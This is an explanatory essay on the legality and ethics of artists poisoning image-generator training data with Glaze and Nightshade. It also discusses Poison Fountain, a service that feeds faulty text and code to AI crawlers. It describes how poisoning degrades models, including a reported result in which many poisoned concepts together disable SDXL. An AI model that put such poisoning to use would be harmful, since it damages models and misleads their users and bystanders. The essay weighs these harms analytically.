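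The prosecutor would have to show an unauthorised act in relation to the developer's computer, though, and the artist only altered her own file. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had bombarded a former employer with emails, and the High Court held that a person who runs a mail server consents to ordinary messages but not to a flood meant to disrupt it. By analogy, a developer that sends out crawlers might consent to receive ordinary pictures but not poisoned ones. The analogy is imperfect because Lennon sent his emails to the server, whereas the developer's crawler collected the artist's picture. It fits much better when the artist uploads the picture directly to the developer, whose terms would also help to prove that she knew she had no permission.

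In the European Union, a 2013 directive requires member states to punish serious, intentional interference with computer systems and data when it is done "without right", so national criminal law decides whether an artist has committed an offence. The EU AI Act addresses developers instead. The Monash researchers write that it requires measures to prevent and detect data poisoning, but this duty, in Article 15, covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and border control, and not ordinary image generators.

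Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, have a separate duty to provide adequate cybersecurity. This duty may cover a large model that generates images among other things, but its wording doesn't mention poisoning. Neither duty gives artists permission to poison anything, because requiring developers to protect their models doesn't make it legal for others to interfere with them.

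### Could removing Glaze be illegal?

The makers of Glaze have raised the possibility that removing its protection is illegal. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) pointed to section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998 to stop people from defeating digital locks. They suggested that applying Glaze likely counts both as an explicit opt-out and as "a measure to control access to copyrighted work", but left the legal question open. If they are right, a mimic who cleans a treated picture may be breaking the law even before training on it, and so may a developer that uses LightShed to clean pictures.

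Section 1201 prohibits circumventing an access control, which keeps people from reaching a work. For a copy control, which lets people see a work but restricts copying, it prohibits only supplying circumvention tools, not circumvention itself. Judge Saylor (2026) explained the distinction in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, in a case record companies brought against Suno, an AI music generator, for downloading songs from YouTube. A measure controls access if it normally requires some information, process or treatment, authorised by the copyright owner, before anyone can reach the work.

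Anybody can open a picture treated with Glaze, and a crawler can copy the whole file without bypassing any access control. Saylor quotes an earlier decision, *Lexmark*, in which the court reasoned that a lock on the back door doesn't control access to a house whose front door has no lock.

The artist's robots.txt line doesn't help either. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI* (*Opinion & Order*, 2025), Judge Stein compared such a line to a "keep off the grass" sign. He held that it doesn't control access and that a crawler doesn't circumvent anything by ignoring it.

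The ruling summarised in Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) is the best support for the makers' theory. Reddit sued over a tool that evades SearchGuard, Google's system for blocking automated visitors to its search results. The defendants argued that SearchGuard couldn't control access to material that people were free to read. The court disagreed and compared SearchGuard to facial recognition that opens a front door for residents but not for other visitors.

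Glaze also affects people and machines differently, since a person sees the painting while a model extracts a false style. An artist could add that the statute defines circumvention to include descrambling a scrambled work, and that removing Glaze's changes from a picture is similar.

I don't think Glaze is comparable to SearchGuard. SearchGuard stops a bot from getting the page, whereas Glaze lets the bot take the picture and interferes with how it is used afterwards. The Reddit court relied on this difference when it dismissed a separate claim under the copy-control provision, reasoning that SearchGuard doesn't affect what people do with content once they have it. If Glaze is a protection measure at all, it is probably closer to a copy control. A mimic could then clean pictures without breaching section 1201, although someone who distributed a program designed to clean them might be liable.

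It is doubtful that Glaze qualifies as a copy control, which has to protect one of the copyright owner's rights. Copyright covers particular works, not an artist's style, as the LightShed project page notes in discussing the Studio Ghibli imitations, and Glaze hinders copying of the style without preventing copying of the picture. The artist could answer that training involves making copies of the picture itself, and that Glaze discourages this. Her argument would depend on whether those copies infringe.

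Nightshade has an even weaker claim because it is meant to make unlicensed training costly and doesn't restrict access or copying. A developer that detects and discards treated images therefore hasn't circumvented anything.

Courts are still deciding what counts as an access control. In a similar case against the music generator Udio, Judge Hellerstein declined to classify YouTube's protection without more facts and noted that an appeal on related questions was pending (*Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). Saylor also deferred the question. Both disputes concern encryption that a downloader allegedly had to bypass, so even a clear win for the record companies might do little for Glaze.

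An artist who sued would also have to show a concrete injury. Vandevelde, Samplin and Leopold (2026), in *The Article III Standing Problem for AI-Scraping Anti-Circumvention Claims*, argue that many plaintiffs in scraping cases can't show one, because they complain only of unauthorised access. All three are lawyers advising defendants. The Reddit court has since accepted that lost licensing income is enough of an injury, but Reddit already sold licences to other AI companies. An artist who had never licensed work for training would find it harder to show that she had lost a sale.

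### Is training without a licence a legal wrong?

Artists who use these tools often say they are resisting theft. Whether training AI on their images without permission is unlawful depends on the country, and US courts haven't given a general answer.

Mindgard's *Nightshade Data Poisoning* reports that in August 2024 a judge allowed artists' copyright claims against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway to go forward. The case is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a class action in which Karla Ortiz is a plaintiff. The judge found the claims plausible but did not decide whether training on the artists' work was illegal, and no final judgment has been reported. The judge also dismissed some state-law claims because federal copyright law displaced them, so the artists have to win mainly on copyright.

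Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. They have an advantage over most artists because they can point to pictures of recognisable characters such as Darth Vader instead of relying on style. A win based on those pictures wouldn't necessarily mean training is unlawful.

Midjourney and other developers rely on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. In June 2025, two federal judges in California, ruling on the evidence before them, accepted that defence for training language models on books. One of them, Vince Chhabria, warned that training would often be unlawful where a model could flood the market with competing work. Illustrators make much the same complaint about image generators.

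In its British case against Stability AI, Getty Images dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the country. In November 2025, the High Court rejected its remaining copyright claim, holding that a model that doesn't store the pictures is not an "infringing copy" of them. The court didn't decide whether training a model in Britain without a licence would be lawful. Getty later received permission to appeal.

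Artists' legal position is strongest in the European Union. The 2019 copyright directive allows commercial developers to copy works for data mining if they have lawful access to them, unless the copyright owner has opted out. For work published online, the opt-out should be machine-readable. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs. A commercial developer that copies a picture in the EU despite a valid opt-out has probably infringed copyright, unless it has another legal basis. Research organisations have a separate exception that artists can't opt out of.

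The line of text that Judge Stein compared to a sign on a lawn can therefore have legal force in Europe. An artist may be able to seek compensation or a court order if a developer has ignored her opt-out. That right doesn't by itself authorise her to damage the developer's model, but it makes it harder for the developer to claim to be the only injured party.

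## Whether it is justified: self-defence, civil disobedience or sabotage

An artist who posts treated pictures on her own website probably commits no crime in the United States, but legality doesn't determine whether an act is right. Supporters call using the tools self-defence, and critics call it an attack on other people's systems. Some academics have suggested that it could be civil disobedience, a public and conscientious breach of law meant to change a law or policy.

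### Self-defence and the stolen lunch

Zhao compared Nightshade to hot sauce in a lunch that keeps disappearing from the office fridge, The Week reported. The comparison covers most of the self-defence argument, since the lunch is yours, asking people to leave it alone hasn't worked, and the sauce affects only colleagues who steal it. Zhao told Document Journal (2023) that opt-outs depend on companies' "conscience and their good behavior".

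Artists have welcomed the tools both as protection for their work and as a deterrent to companies. Autumn Beverly took her work offline after finding it in the LAION dataset, and said that Glaze and Nightshade had given her the confidence to post again, according to MIT Technology Review's *This new data poisoning tool lets artists fight back against generative AI* (2023). Eva Toorenent, an illustrator, hoped companies would think twice because they risked "destroying their entire model". Such a deterrent works only if companies believe the damage could happen.

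Ritu Jyoti, an analyst at the research firm IDC, says that if an artist has masked a public image and a company takes it without permission, the result is the company's problem. Thomson and Angus, two communication scholars in Australia, suggest seeing data poisoning as a response to an intrusion on artists' "fundamental moral rights". In *What is AI poisoning*, the computer scientist Mirjalili (2025) calls artists' use of it a "defence mechanism", but also warns that poisoned models can create security risks for users.

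The usual objection is that you may not set a trap, even for a thief. TechCrunch's *Nightshade, the tool that 'poisons' data, gives artists a fighting chance* (2024) opens by saying that "Intentionally poisoning someone else is never morally right", then asks who wouldn't resort to "petty vengeance" over a stolen lunch. Doctoring food to hurt a thief who eats it may be an offence, but making it very hot because you like it that way is not. The best-known American case on traps is *Katko v. Briney* (1971), in which an Iowa couple rigged a shotgun in an empty farmhouse and it badly injured a man who had broken in to take old bottles. He won damages because the court put human safety above the protection of property.

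Much of that objection doesn't apply to Nightshade. Nobody is physically injured when a model draws a cat by mistake, and a developer can go back to an earlier version of the model. The treated picture also still serves the artist's purpose, because people can look at it as before.

But a trap is also wrong because it can injure a firefighter as easily as a burglar, and this part of the objection does apply to Nightshade. It works on any model that trains on enough of the poisoned pictures, whatever the developer's reasons or legal rights. The person who gets the bad result is often a user who took nothing, so a closer comparison would be a café that serves stolen lunches to its customers.

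Warning matters too, because a visible deterrent, such as spikes on a wall, gives people a chance to stay away. Developers have had a general warning, since Shan and colleagues released Nightshade publicly and told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about the work before publishing it. They advise artists not to label individual pictures as poisoned, but an artist can still give fair warning by asking crawlers to stay away from her whole site. A developer who collects her pictures anyway has ignored a clear request. The lunch comparison holds up fairly well if the artist has posted such a notice, but otherwise Nightshade looks much more like a trap.

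The comparison also holds only if a theft has taken place. The artist still has her picture after someone copies it, and American courts haven't settled whether training on the copy is unlawful. Someone who thinks such training is fair use won't regard it as theft.

### The charge of sabotage

The best-known statement from an AI company came from OpenAI, the only leading image-generator maker to reply when Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked about the tools. A spokesperson said the company was working to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse". The remark is weak evidence for 80 Level's claims that it proves OpenAI regards artists' use of Glaze and Nightshade as abuse and suggests that the tools work. The spokesperson declined to discuss data poisoning directly, and companies also prepare for attacks that have never succeeded.

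Entrepreneur reported that one critic had called Nightshade "illegal" hacking, and DailyAI reported that it had been compared to a cyberattack, but neither said who made the criticism. Axios used "sabotage" in the headline of *"Poison pill" could sabotage AI trained with unlicensed images* (2023), but the article neutrally describes a way to penalise developers without suing them. GZERO Media classes data poisoning as a kind of cyberattack but says it "isn't all bad", because copyright holders use it defensively.

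The firmest rejection of data poisoning comes from *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026), which tested whether poisoned datasets could mislead AI systems that do science. The researchers kept the datasets off the public internet and wrote that they did not advocate such poisoning "under any circumstances". However, fabricated scientific data can mislead people about the world, which is more serious than making an image generator produce a bad picture of a dog.

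Even committed supporters of AI seldom object to Glaze and Nightshade on principle. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities. In the pro-AI communities, it found 63 posts about image cloaking (its category for Glaze and Nightshade), data poisoning or traps for crawlers, nearly all of them about cloaking. Fourteen of the posts criticised the tools. Six questioned whether they work, two said artists were free to use them, and none opposed their use in principle. This is a small sample of hobbyists' posts, without the comments below them, and is not evidence of what developers think. It does suggest that many AI enthusiasts consider the tools ineffective rather than immoral.

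Nightshade still faces a serious objection, whoever raises it. An artist who objects to a company's conduct can refuse to deal with the company, sue it or campaign against it. If she damages its product instead, she acts as judge in her own case, on a question the courts haven't decided. She can't control how far the damage goes or who suffers it. And if artists may do this over copyright, other groups may do it over their own grievances, and everyone who relies on public data will have less reason to trust it.

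Comparing the tool with a cyberattack adds little to this argument, because people use the same technique for very different ends. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that criminals had used similar tools for years, for example to fool satellite or GPS systems. Litan declined to judge the ethics of Nightshade but thought artists "totally justified in their frustrations and response". The police use the technique too. *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime*, from the Australian Federal Police, describes a tool that alters images to make it harder for criminals to turn them into deepfakes or child abuse material. Few people would condemn that as sabotage.

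Nightshade is literally sabotage whenever it works as intended, because it puts pressure on developers by impairing their models. Glaze barely qualifies, because it spoils attempts to imitate an artist's style but leaves the base model working.

### Civil disobedience

The Monash University researchers writing in Stuff start from the idea that breaking the law can be justified when legally approved practices cause serious injustice. They argue that data poisoning may be ethical civil disobedience if AI companies, with the state's approval, harm people's rights, including those to privacy, copyright, secure work and safety. They cite Rosa Parks and the Montgomery bus boycott, and quote the philosopher John Rawls, who called civil disobedience one of the "stabilising devices" of a constitutional system. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), a paper on disguising written text, similarly describes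 poisoning as a response to the exploitation of people's data and distinguishes nonviolent resistance from "vigilantism".

Rawls defines civil disobedience more narrowly in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) than the Monash article suggests. He describes an illegal act that is public, nonviolent and conscientious, and usually meant to change the law or a government's policies. The people who commit it give fair notice and accept the legal consequences, which shows the majority that they are sincere and respect the law in general.

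An artist who uses Nightshade on pictures on her own site may not be breaking any law, and lawful resistance is ordinary protest, which needs less justification than civil disobedience. But for Rawls, what mattered was whether people would continue even if the courts upheld the rule they opposed, so an artist who would keep using Nightshade after a judge ruled against it could still count as civilly disobedient.

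Openness is a bigger difficulty. Parks refused to give up her seat in front of a busload of people, and the police arrested her. Nightshade's changes are hidden in the pixels, and its users can remain anonymous. The tool's public release makes the campaign public, but not each person's part in it. Some artists are more open. In a January 2024 post reproduced by DailyAI, Kelly McKernan, one of the artists suing the image-generator companies, shared a painting about AI "cannibalizing" human creatives and hinted at what would happen to anyone who scraped it. Signing treated work in this way comes much closer to Rawls's idea.

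Rawls's account also fits the artists' grievance poorly. He reserved civil disobedience mainly for serious violations of equal basic liberties and of fair equality of opportunity, after normal political appeals had failed. He thought questions of economic distribution were usually too contested to justify it. Whether artists should receive licence fees looks more like a distributive question, and their lawsuits are still going on. Nightshade also pressures companies through their costs, whereas Rawls had in mind appeals to the public's sense of justice.

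The Montgomery boycotters used a milder tactic than poisoning, since they stopped riding the buses but did not damage them. The equivalent for AI training is a data strike. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, explains that people in a data strike delete or withhold their work. Some fan-fiction writers have taken their stories off public sites to keep them out of training data, while others have posted sexually explicit stories to spoil it. A data strike doesn't damage anyone's model, but artists who find clients online lose a way to reach them.

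### Can sabotage be right?

The Monash researchers cite civil disobedience, but also workers who fought for their rights by breaking farm machinery or putting salt in hotel sugar bowls. They call data poisoning a modern version of such acts. These workers are a closer match for Nightshade's users than Rosa Parks is, because they too acted covertly and put pressure on an owner by making something work badly.

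The historical examples don't show that Nightshade is justified, because the researchers present them as history and don't argue that each act was right. The examples also differ in who was harmed. Breaking a machine cost the farmer money, while the hotel workers' salt affected the guests. Someone who thinks the hotel workers went too far because of the guests should also worry about Nightshade's effect on people who use image generators.

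Other philosophers leave more room for covert resistance than Rawls did. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas argues that secret or even destructive disobedience can be justified against serious injustice, provided that people respect others' important interests and look for the least harmful means that could work. On this view, poisoning training data could be justified even if it is sabotage, depending on how serious the wrong is, whether something milder would work and how much it harms people who had no part in the wrong.

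### Five questions about the two tools

| Question | Glaze | Nightshade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What is the aim? | To stop others from copying one artist's style | To make unlicensed training costly, so that companies buy licences |
| Who is hit? | A person who fine-tunes a model on that artist's pictures | A developer that trains on enough treated pictures, and the model's users |
| What harm could bystanders suffer? | Almost none | Wrong or poor images for users; extra costs for small projects and researchers |
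| Are there milder alternatives? | Few, apart from withholding work | Opt-outs, blocking crawlers, lawsuits and withholding work, all with gaps |
| How open is it? | The tool is public and its makers publish its limits; the changes are hidden | The tool is public; the changes are hidden and the makers advise against labels |

Glaze does well on nearly every criterion. Artists use it to protect their own style from someone trying to copy it, and that person loses only the copy. The main ethical worry is that artists may trust it too much.

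Nightshade is harder to judge, first because of its aim. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of Snorkel AI, which helps companies build language models, distinguished people whose goal is "don't scrape me" from people who are actively trying to ruin a model. He considered it unethical, for example, to poison the data that teaches self-driving cars to recognise stop signs.

Nightshade's makers say they aim to raise the price of unlicensed data, not to break models, which would put them on the acceptable side of Hancock's line. Yet their paper reports that many separate attacks can together disable a model for every prompt, even prompts that contain no targeted words. With 500 poisoned concepts, SDXL's FID reached 47.4, close to the 49.4 of a model that produces random noise. Even prompts for "a person" or "a painting" produced images close to static.

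A commercial model is unlikely to take in that much poison, but the result matters for judging intent. Artists could wreck the whole model without coordinating, because the damage could build up from many people each poisoning a word of their own. The makers knew this when they released the tool, and they presented the result as a strength of the method. Even if they sincerely prefer that companies buy licences, they can't call a broken model an accident.

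The case for Nightshade also depends on whether artists have milder options, and these have improved since 2023. Zhang and colleagues note that more than a million customers of Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. Blocking refuses access without damaging anything, but it's little help to an artist who relies on a portfolio site or social network she doesn't control, or whose fans repost her pictures elsewhere. An artist with her own website now has a weaker claim that poisoning is her only option, particularly in the European Union, where an opt-out can have legal force.

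### Bystanders

Poisoning would do little harm to most users of an image generator. A person who asks for a dog and gets a cat can see the mistake and try another model. Mistakes are harder to spot when the user doesn't know the object or art style. The Monash researchers worry that people trust AI too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is supposed to resist. Their worry applies mainly to written answers, because a wrong answer can look correct.

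The damage can also affect other artists. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art", the model could no longer properly imitate Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy painter, although they hadn't targeted his name. Whelan might welcome this, but a painter who uses the model for sketches might object.

Nightshade may hurt small open-source projects most, although Zhao justifies it by saying that AI companies "hold all the cards". Small projects are more likely to update an existing model with a modest batch of new pictures, which is when Nightshade needs the fewest images, and less likely to have staff who can build filters. Retraining may not fix the damage. In one experiment, a model trained on 500 poisoned images still failed on the target concept 84% of the time after training on 200,000 more clean ones. A large company could afford a failed run much more easily. Not all small projects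 are innocent, though, since hobbyists have used freely available models for much of the style mimicry that artists complain about.

The Nightshade team regards research and commercial use as entirely different, but a poisoned picture has the same effect on both, even where European law lets a research organisation copy the work despite an opt-out.

Defenders of Nightshade reply that anyone who trains a model can avoid all this by buying a licence or leaving the picture out. This is a good answer to a company whose own crawler ignores opt-outs. It works less well for a university group that downloads a dataset someone else compiled, because the group can't tell which pictures are poisoned and can't negotiate with millions of artists. Licensing also favours firms that already own large image libraries or can afford them. Nor does the reply address the harm to users, who have no say in what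 a developer trains on. The developer shares the blame for that harm, since it chose the data and can test a model before release, but the artist is still partly to blame.

### When the aim is to harm AI

Poison Fountain, which came to public attention in January 2026, has a much broader aim than protecting pictures. It gives website owners an endless stream of faulty text and code to feed to AI crawlers. Landymore (2026) reported in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that its organisers say machine intelligence threatens the human species and that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One of them said that nothing could stop the technology's advance and that "What's left is weapons".

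Zhang and colleagues checked 322 documents from the service by hand and found that 68% contained at least one error, such as broken logic or an invented fact. A standard public procedure for cleaning code data kept 93.6% of the code samples, almost the same share as for real code. The researchers didn't train a model on the material, so they don't know how much damage it does.

By the organisers' own statement, the project is on the wrong side of Hancock's line. Website owners who join it aren't defending their own work, because the poison is purpose-made and unrelated to what they publish. A developer can't satisfy the organisers by paying for a licence, because they object to the model's existence, not to how the developer got the data. The possible harm to bystanders is also worse, because a programmer may not notice faulty code suggested by an AI assistant, and the fault can then reach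 people who have never used AI.

The organisers could claim a different kind of self-defence, on behalf of humanity. Even if they are right that AI is dangerous, it's hard to see how poisoning training data would reduce the danger. If nothing can stop the technology, bad data won't either, and a powerful model isn't obviously safer if it makes more mistakes.

Poison Fountain is more open about its purpose than Nightshade, which shows that openness alone can't justify poisoning. It's also less fair to crawlers that follow sites' rules. Zhang and colleagues found that the service's own web address returns generated material for every request, including requests for robots.txt.
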